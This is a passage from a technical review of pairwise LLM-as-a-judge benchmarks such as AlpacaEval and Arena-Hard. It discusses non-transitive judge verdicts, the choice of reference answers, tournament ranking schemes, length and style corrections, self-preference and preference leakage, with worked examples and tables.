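| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 1.86% | 0.263 |
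| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.263 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, non-transitivity was about twice as common in the close triplet as in the distant one (68 prompts versus 32). Most of these cases involve ties, and without the tie band the counts fall to 23 and 2. A judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle on a quarter of the prompts, so full cycles are rare even among close models.

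GPT-3.5 Turbo looks far worse than GPT-4 Turbo on the hard measure, but almost all of its violations disappear without the tie band. It often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which pulled its average probabilities towards one half and into the band. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also the less consistent judge on the soft measure, which does not depend on the band, with about twice the deviation of GPT-4 Turbo.

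### Different rankings without a cycle

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect on whole win rates with three models. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The prediction for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4o is ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.
2. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus is ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75.
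3. The leads add up to 0.75, which corresponds to a win rate of 68%.

The observed win rate was 72%, a lead of 0.94. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are therefore tied when GPT-4o is the reference generator, but 4 points apart when Claude 3 Opus is. This single case is weak evidence. If every verdict were a plain win or loss and the three win rates were independent, the discrepancy of 0.19 would have a standard error of about 0.13. The real error is smaller because the comparisons share prompts and the verdicts are probabilities, but chance could still account for much of the discrepancy.

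Xu and colleagues then ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference generator. Only four models (20%) had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank from one list to another. Yet no three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates, so all 20 can be put in a single order where each model beats every model below it.

Both findings can hold because a cycle depends only on which side of 50% each win rate falls, while a ranking against a reference depends on the exact win rates. A change from 68% to 72% can move a model past another in the ranking without crossing 50%.

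Counting unchanged ranks also makes small disagreements look large. If two lists of 20 models differ only in four swaps between neighbours, eight models have moved and 60% have kept their rank. The lists still agree on 186 of 190 pairs, which gives a Kendall's tau of .96. Two very similar rankings could therefore produce a figure of 61%. Xu and colleagues also don't report how many rank changes chance would produce.

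A cycle did appear with only one judge call per prompt and the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions, the soft measure applied to overall win rates averaged 0.00054, compared with 0.00040 for the full procedure. AlpacaEval calls the judge only once per prompt, so its published scores probably resemble those from this noisier procedure.

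### Position bias and inconsistent criteria

A judge's verdicts on a single prompt can be non-transitive because of position bias or because its criteria change between comparisons. A judge whose criteria change might prefer answer A to B for accuracy, B to C for layout and C to A for brevity.

To separate the two, Xu and colleagues picked out the prompts on which the judge favoured the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. In the close triplet, GPT-4 Turbo did so on 217 prompts, and only one of them was non-transitive. Of the other 588 prompts, 67 (11%) were non-transitive.

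The method of sorting violations exaggerates the role of position bias, which seems to explain nearly all of them. An average verdict usually lands in the tie band because the judge changed its preference when the answers were swapped, so violations involving ties fall into the second group almost automatically. The judge also changes its preference more often when the answers are close in quality, which is where shifting criteria would matter most. Still, one prompt in 217 is very little evidence for inconsistent criteria under AlpacaEval's standard instructions.

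Other instructions to the judge produced more such evidence:

| Instructions to GPT-4 Turbo | Prompts unaffected by order | Non-transitive among these | Non-transitive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 217 | 1 | 68 |
| Choose directly, with a checklist | 227 | 0 | 64 |
| Explain, then choose | 301 | 1 | 153 |
| Explain, then choose, with a checklist | 268 | 5 | 177 |
| Explain, then choose, ties allowed | 210 | 5 | 144 |
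| Explain, then choose, with a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 10 | 193 |

When the judge wrote an explanation before choosing, it was less sensitive to the order of the answers, but the number of non-transitive prompts more than doubled. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the judge to apply its own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. Arena-Hard's judge also writes before it chooses and can declare a tie, so it may be less transitive on single prompts than AlpacaEval's judge.

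Showing the judge the answers in both orders can reduce non-transitive cases if the judge is good enough. With GPT-4 Turbo, there were 17% to 44% fewer such cases than with a random order. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose verdicts depended on answer order for more than 96% of prompts, there were slightly more.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) traced most violations of transitivity to the way evaluators record ties. They collected several models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench and the 500 of Arena-Hard, and measured how many sets of four or five answers contained at least one non-transitive triplet. GPT-4o's judgments produced at least one in 11.7% of the sets of four and 24.3% of the sets of five. The second figure is higher partly because a set of five answers contains ten triplets, while a set of four contains only four.

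The standard procedure records a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree, even if the judge was confident in one order and nearly undecided in the other. Wang and colleagues instead add the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders and choose the outcome with the highest total. For sets of five, this reduced the failure rate from 24.3% to 6.0% with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 15.2% to 4.4% with Llama-3.1-70B.

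Accuracy improved much less. Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with human-checked labels rose from 80.4% to 81.6%. Many of the original violations therefore came from discarding the judge's confidence, and removing them did little to help the judge recognize good answers. AlpacaEval 2 already keeps this confidence information by averaging probabilities.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that intransitivity is common and worsens with weaker judges. Wang and colleagues' results mostly agree. In their tests, the small Llama-3.2-3B had a failure rate of 54.7% on sets of five. However, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was more consistent than the 27-billion-parameter version, so size does not reliably predict consistency.

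### Whether averaging makes one reference good enough

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges are non-transitive on individual prompts but argue that averaging hundreds of verdicts leaves transitivity "sufficiently valid" for ranking models.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) gives a reason to think that inconsistent judging does limited damage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict between two texts changes the log-likelihood of the results by exactly the difference in the texts' strengths. Judges are inconsistent mainly about texts of nearly equal strength, where a reversal hardly changes the log-likelihood.

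Six judges were tested on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 graded student essays. No judge produced a measurable share of full cycles, and nearly all violations of transitivity involved ties. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the correlation between a judge's violation rate and the accuracy of its ranking was −.61, which was not statistically significant after correction. Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of .90.

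These results support averaging over many opponents more than using a single reference. Brocai and Becker fitted strengths to comparisons among the texts, so an odd result against one text could be offset by results against others. They also note that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similar models, where evaluators most often argue about rankings.

The overall win rates of Xu and colleagues fit the defence fairly well. Their average soft deviation of 0.0004 corresponds to a prediction error of two to three percentage points near a win rate of 50%. Sampling noise could explain much of the deviation, because a single win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.

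In their replication on AlpacaEval's prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues show how many of the 55 pairs of models change order when the models are ranked against a single reference instead of by comparing every pair.

| Reference generator | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B | .964 | 1 |
| Average of all 11 | .851 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B or Guanaco 65B | .818 | 5 |
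| GPT-4 Turbo (Preview) | .782 | 6 |
| Falcon 40B | .600 | 11 |

These errors come from both non-transitivity and the loss of separation that very strong and very weak references cause. An average reference ranks more than nine in ten pairs of models correctly, which is enough to sort models into rough tiers but not to tell which of two closely ranked models is better. A poorly chosen reference can also misplace models that are further apart.

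Averaging over more prompts cancels errors that go in different directions on different prompts, but the example with code and prose involves no errors. A model with uneven skills can gain or lose places with each change of reference, however large the benchmark. To estimate how much this matters, an evaluator could fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the pairs, simulate verdicts from it, and check whether changing the reference alters the ranking more with the real verdicts than with the simulated ones.

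### Comparing every model with every other

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other on every prompt. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results and express the strengths as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model's rating then depends on all 19 opponents.

They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking from September 2024, using Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation, which is based on differences in rank position.

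| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Spearman, length-controlled | Kendall, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, single reference | 81.4% | 63.2% | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 86.3% |

With length control, Kendall's tau rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means the number of pairs ordered differently from the Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. Length control alone had reduced AlpacaEval's count from 35 to 17.

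Four pairs changed order in the full rankings. GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) moved ahead of Yi-Large, GPT-4-0314 and Claude 3 Sonnet both moved ahead of Qwen1.5-72B, and Claude 2 moved ahead of Mistral Medium. All four changes brought the ranking closer to the Arena's, but the models in each pair were nearly tied. They were less than 2 points apart on AlpacaEval and between 1 and 9 Elo points apart in the round-robin, where a 1-point lead corresponds to winning 50.1% of comparisons. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse several of these pairs, so the gain with length control is too small to show that round-robin rankings agree better with people in general.

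Xu and colleagues also drew 2,000 random subsets of each size from the 20 models, and the round-robin ranking had the higher average correlation at every size. They did not use length control in this test, and the subsets all came from the same models and verdicts.

A round-robin ranking also depends on which models are included. In the example with code and prose, A wins 125 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 110, so a round-robin puts A first even though B beats both other models directly. Without C, B would come first. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that if preferences are strongly non-transitive, there may be no coherent overall ranking. A round-robin then gives a reasonable average over the models in the pool.

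### Cheaper tournaments

A round-robin with 20 models needs 190 pairings on every prompt, ten times as many as using one of the 20 as the reference. To reduce the cost, Xu and colleagues designed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which borrows from binary search and from Swiss-system tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

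1. The new model meets a randomly chosen model from the ranking on all the prompts.
2. The program fits the Bradley-Terry strengths again.
3. The new model meets the opponent closest to it in strength that it has not met yet, and the program updates the strengths.
4. This continues until the new model has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 pairings, compared with 20 for a full round-robin and 1 for a fixed reference. The savings grow with the number of models:

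| Models to rank | Single reference from the pool | SWIM | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 pairings | 65 pairings | 190 pairings |
| 100 | 99 pairings | 567 pairings | 4,950 pairings |

SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the full round-robin's did, though Xu and colleagues tested this only without length control. SWIM also concentrates comparisons on closely matched models, where they are most informative but judges are least consistent.

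Arena-Lite (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also drops the reference answers and compares the candidates directly in a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates one model, so ranking 20 models takes 19 comparisons per prompt, no more than with a fixed reference from the pool. One wrong verdict can eliminate a good answer early, and the method relies on many prompts to even out such errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues object that such matching schemes complicate evaluation and prefer to improve the choice of a single reference.

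*Fewer Battles, More Gain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead chooses which pairs of models to compare next using statistical estimates of each model's ability. Adaptive methods like this suit a live arena, where results arrive continuously. They are less convenient for a research group that wants to score one new model, because the model's score depends on which opponents the method selected.

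### Several references at once

Using a few reference models is a compromise between using just one and comparing every pair of models. *WildBench* (2024) compares each candidate with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat, because a single reference model can make the results "noisy and biased". A candidate earns 1 for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, -0.5 for a slightly worse one and -1 for a much worse one. Its score is the average over 1,024 tasks and all three reference models.

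Averaging a candidate's scores against three references reduces the effect of an unusually good match-up with one of them. It also hides such match-ups, so the separate scores are worth publishing alongside the average. If one candidate scores higher than another against two references but lower against the third, their ranking is less certain than the average makes it look.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that on Arena-Hard 2, the ranking from a single random reference was close to the all-pairs ranking on average. With more references, the agreement varied less from one random selection to another, so additional references are most useful as protection against an unlucky choice.

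Comparing 20 candidates with three outside references takes 60 pairings, almost as many as SWIM's 65. SWIM chooses better-matched opponents, but with fixed references, a later evaluator can score a new model in three pairings and doesn't need the other candidates' answers.

A small study may not need a reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair when there are up to three models, because three models form three pairs, which is no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside reference. For a new method with an obvious predecessor, they advise comparing the two directly and drawing no conclusions about other pairs.

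## Length, style and shared origin of judge and reference

A comparison with a stored answer also compares length, layout and word choice. GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers in AlpacaEval 2 average 2,049 characters, so Claude 3 Opus's answers, which average 1,388, look brief beside them. The same answers would look long if the references were much shorter. If the judge favors long answers, headings or familiar phrasing, a candidate's score depends partly on how it differs from the reference in these features. Evaluators can estimate and remove part of the effect of length and formatting. It is harder to correct for a judge that wrote the reference answers, or for a candidate that was trained on the judge's outputs.

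### The length correction in AlpacaEval

To estimate what a candidate's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For candidate m, reference generator b and prompt x, it has three terms:

chance that m wins on x = logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model.

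- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the candidate's general lead in strength over the reference generator.
- **Length:** d is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The weight φ shows how strongly length goes together with winning for this candidate.
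- **Prompt difficulty:** γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the reference generator, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much the candidate's results depend on it. This term corrects no bias. It accounts for variation between prompts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other weights for each candidate separately, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. Finally they set the length term to zero and average over the prompts:

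length-controlled win rate = average of logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Take a made-up candidate with a general lead of −0.4 and a length weight of 0.8, on three prompts:

| Prompt | Candidate's answer | Length term | Difficulty term | Win chance | Win chance without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one standard deviation longer | +0.61 | +0.3 | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | half a standard deviation longer | +0.37 | −0.3 | 41.8% | 33.2% |
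| 3 | one standard deviation shorter | −0.61 | 0 | 26.7% | 40.1% |
| Average | | | | 43.7% | 40.3% |

The correction takes points away on the first two prompts and gives some back on the third, for a net loss of 3.4 points.

On the real leaderboard of March 2024, the changes were often much larger:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
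| GPT-4 Turbo (the reference generator) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 samples | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The small open Snorkel model led GPT-4-0613 by 19 points before the length correction and trailed it by 0.2 points afterwards. Open models trained on preferences fell the most places in the ranking, which is consistent with Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that some developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

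The correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for the improvement is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The weight φ captures everything correlated with length, including extra detail that a reader would want. A candidate whose longer answers are more complete therefore loses some credit it deserves.

Short answers can also inflate the length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only those that were much better than the reference answer and about as long. The losing answers were then mostly short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ, now part of the method, reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

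### Candidates that are always longer

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that the correction assumes each candidate gives some long answers and some short ones, which AlpacaEval does not check. Statisticians call this assumption positivity. To estimate the effect of a treatment, they need to observe each kind of subject both with and without it.

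Suppose every answer from a candidate is exactly one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, and the candidate wins 55% of the time. A general lead of 0.2 with no length effect and a general lead of −0.4 with a length weight φ of 0.79 fit these results equally well, but the length-controlled win rate is 55% in the first case and 40% in the second. The penalty on φ favours the first explanation, so a candidate whose answers are always longer will probably keep too much of its advantage. If its answers vary in length but never get as short as the reference answers, the regression can estimate a trend but has to extrapolate it to lengths for which there are no verdicts.

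D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their experiments. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on answers by GPT-4 Turbo, its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Another of their training recipes raised the win rate by only 5.08 points and the average length by only 520 characters, but it improved the model far more on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, by 7.65 points against 2.45.

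This is weak evidence for the objection. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, the two models' gains were close, at 5.95 and 5.05 points. A third model's answers grew by 6,108 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell slightly. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say the violation is possible but do not report how often the candidate's answers were longer than the reference answers. Evaluators can check this for any candidate by plotting the length differences. If few differences are near or below zero, the length-controlled score depends on extrapolation.

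### Style control

Arena-Hard's correction covers formatting as well as length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method for people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies it to Arena-Hard. It adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that A beats B = logistic(s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

The z values compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then normalized. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520, whereas AlpacaEval's formula treats both gaps alike.

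A program estimates the strengths and the four style weights together, and the leaderboard uses only the strengths. On Arena-Hard, a candidate with plainer formatting than the reference regains some points if the judge's verdicts favor formatting.

In a regression on Chatbot Arena votes, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If a z value of 1 stands for one standard deviation, an answer longer by that amount has its chance of winning raised from 50% to about 56%. When the regression left out length, the weight for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

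These modest weights rearranged the ranking. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The four style weights are the same for every model, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each candidate. Sharing the weights helps with the positivity problem, because evaluators can estimate the effect of length from verdicts on other models even if one candidate always writes long answers. But they have to assume that length affects verdicts equally whichever model wrote the answer.

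LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression attributes some of the gain in accuracy to length.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the four style features. The corrected score still measures preference, whichever features are included. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

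### When the judge wrote the reference answers

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and also judges them. If a judge favours its own writing (self-preference), every candidate is at a disadvantage.

A constant advantage for the reference answers would make the reference generator look stronger than it is without changing the candidates' ranking. If the advantage were 0.5 logits, a candidate that would otherwise win 50% of comparisons would win 38%, and one that would otherwise win 20% would win 13%. The ranking changes only if the advantage the judge gives its own answers is larger against some candidates than against others.

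*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for self-preference with summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 each wrote summaries, then compared their own with those of the other models and of people, with each pair shown in both orders. For any two models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%. If both had judged by the same standards, the rates would have added up to exactly 100%, so at least one model in each pair leaned towards its own summaries.

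GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, and the better the models recognized it, the more they preferred it. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers say correlation alone cannot prove it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models rate low-perplexity text, which a model can easily predict, higher than people do, whether or not the judge wrote it. This could explain self-preference without the judge recognising its own writing. A judge would then favour its own reference answers because they are familiar, along with any candidate in a similar style.

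A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, if they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers. Judges still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions where they did poorly.

Those are also the questions on which a judge is most likely to be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer, and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor. Only the excess over this control counts as self-preference. On AlpacaEval's prompts, where three other language models decided which answer was better, the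 results included:

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |

The smallest model chose almost at random, which earlier methods would have counted as strong self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the self-preference measured across all their experiments exceeds the control.

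That average is a poor guide to the judges that benchmarks use, because it includes many small models that were mostly guessing. Among the Qwen models in the table, the excess grows with size from 3B upwards, and at 32B it is more than half of the original figure. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment with GPT-4, GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries about 20 points less often than other models' worse summaries. This result comes from only 163 examples, but it contradicts a simple rule that stronger judges favour themselves more.

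Suppose AlpacaEval's judge had the same excess as Qwen2.5 32B, and a candidate's answer was truly better than the reference answer on 40% of the prompts. By a rough calculation, the candidate would lose 0.4 × 11.9, or nearly 5 points, on those prompts alone.

### When the candidate learned from the judge

Developers often train models on answers written by a stronger model. If that stronger model also serves as the judge, it may favour the models trained on its answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name. Preference leakage benefits only some candidates, so it can change the ranking, unlike a judge's constant preference for its own reference answers.

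In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and each set of answers was used to fine-tune a separate copy of Mistral 7B. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned copies against one another on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, without using the benchmarks' stored reference answers.

For each pair of teachers, the preference leakage score measures how much higher each student's win rate is when its own teacher judges than it is on average across the two teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The same holds for Gemini's student, so the leakage score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap in percentage points between a student's win rates under the two judges.

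| Student | Teachers compared | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |

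Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may judge answers so similarly that neither favours its own student much over the other's. Leakage therefore seems to depend on how different the teachers are, so an evaluator can't assume that every judge favours its students by 20 points.

Li and colleagues then varied the link between teacher and judge, and the training method, using Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini:

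| Link or training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them (GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo) | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| A distant relative wrote them (GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 3.3% | 2.2% |
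| Judge only chose between pairs of the student's answers | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Judge's answers served only as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% |

Leakage is almost as strong when it passes through an intermediate model, so a developer can introduce it by training on a public dataset without knowing where the answers came from. It also grew with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, with no clear safe level.

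The judges did not recognize their students' answers much better than chance, but a small classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had evidently picked up traits from their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. Style control counts headers and lists, so it would catch only part of this leakage.

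Leakage could also explain the result that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute to length. The model they found suspicious was trained directly on GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and AlpacaEval 2's usual judge is a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

### A new judge with the old reference answers

Evaluators can replace the judge without generating new reference answers. The Allen Institute for AI evaluates Olmo 3, its family of open models, on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers as the reference. The judge no longer grades its own answers, but both GPT models come from OpenAI.

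Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference throughout. The table shows the length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and how many points they changed with each of the other two:

| Candidate | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Change with Claude 3 Opus as judge | Change with Mistral Large as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.4% | +2.9 | +7.1 |
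| Mistral Large | 32.7% | −4.5 | +12.8 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 30.2% | −9.7 | +4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3% | −2.6 | +9.6 |

Only Claude's score rose when Claude was the judge. With Mistral Large as the judge, all four scores rose, Mistral Large's the most. The ranking stayed the same, and both judges still rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. Four candidates are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same when the judge changes.

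LMSYS found larger changes on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4-0314 wrote the reference answers. The last column gives the change in win rate in logits, so that changes at different win rates are comparable.

| Candidate | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Change (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 78.0% | 76.3% | −0.10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 71.8% | +0.51 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8% | 63.6% | +0.69 |
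| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5% | 56.1% | +0.59 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9% | 30.6% | −0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 34.7% | +0.48 |
| Yi-34B | 23.1% | 46.6% | +1.07 |
| Starling 7B | 23.0% | 45.0% | +1.01 |

Claude models gained when Claude was the judge, but Yi and Starling gained more. LMSYS noticed that Claude rarely called one answer much better than another and was lenient about small errors in code and mathematics. Leniency pulls scores towards 50%, which helps weak models but can't explain why Claude 3 Opus moved further above 50%. Either Claude favours answers from Claude models, or GPT-4 Turbo had been favouring the reference answers, which came from an older model in its own family. The table isn't enough to tell which.

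The ranking also changed, with GPT-4-0613 dropping below GPT-3.5 Turbo, Yi and Starling. By LMSYS's measure, agreement with Chatbot Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7%. A judge unrelated to the reference generator is therefore not necessarily better.

Changing the judge also affects the length correction. AlpacaEval's stored estimates of prompt difficulty come from the old judge's verdicts, so evaluators should re-estimate them or check that doing so makes no difference.

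### Reference answers written by people

Before AlpacaEval, evaluators often used answers from existing datasets as the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) did so when it introduced DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For summaries of Reddit posts, the references were written by people. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO, the established reinforcement-learning method.

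In their dialogue experiment, each prompt instead came with two answers by a language model, and the reference was the one people had preferred. DPO was the only computationally efficient method in the experiment that improved on these references.

A judge's preference for longer answers also affects these comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time under simple instructions and 54% when it was also instructed to value concision. People chose DPO's 58% of the time.

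Human-written references may also be easier for a model to beat when another model is the judge. In the news experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, all three judges favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. Without human ratings, it is unclear how much of this preference reflected bias rather than a real difference in quality.

A 61% win rate against Reddit users' summaries therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 61% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. To compare them, an evaluator would need to know how much the two sets of reference answers differ in quality, but the Reddit users and GPT-4 Turbo never answered the same prompts.

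Even the size of an improvement in win rate depends on the reference. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are fairly consistent in quality, while summaries written by thousands of Reddit users vary widely. Suppose half of the human-written summaries are 2 logits stronger than a candidate and half are 2 logits weaker. The candidate wins 50% of the time, and an improvement of 0.4 logits raises this to 54%. Against a single, evenly matched reference generator, the same improvement would raise it to 60%.

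## How the system prompt changes the answers being compared

The length and style of a model's answers depend on its instructions as well as its training. If an evaluator tells one of the two models to be brief, the judge sees different answers and the win rate changes, even though neither model has changed. The size and direction of the change depend on which model gets the instruction and how it responds.

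### Four setups

An evaluator can run both models without a system prompt, give both the same text, give each the default its developer recommends, or give a prompt to one side only. In Bradley-Terry terms, a system prompt adds an amount e, which may be negative, to a model's strength s. For candidate C and reference generator R:

candidate's lead = (s_C + e_C) − (s_R + e_R)

In a made-up example, a candidate model and a reference generator are equally strong without system prompts. A system prompt written for the candidate raises the candidate's strength by 0.5 logits and the reference generator's by 0.2. The reference generator's default prompt raises that generator's strength by 0.4 logits.

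| Setup | Candidate's lead | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt on either side | 0 | 50.0% |
| The candidate's text on both sides | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 57.4% |
| Each model's own default | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 52.5% |
| The candidate's text on the candidate's side only | 0.5 | 62.2% |
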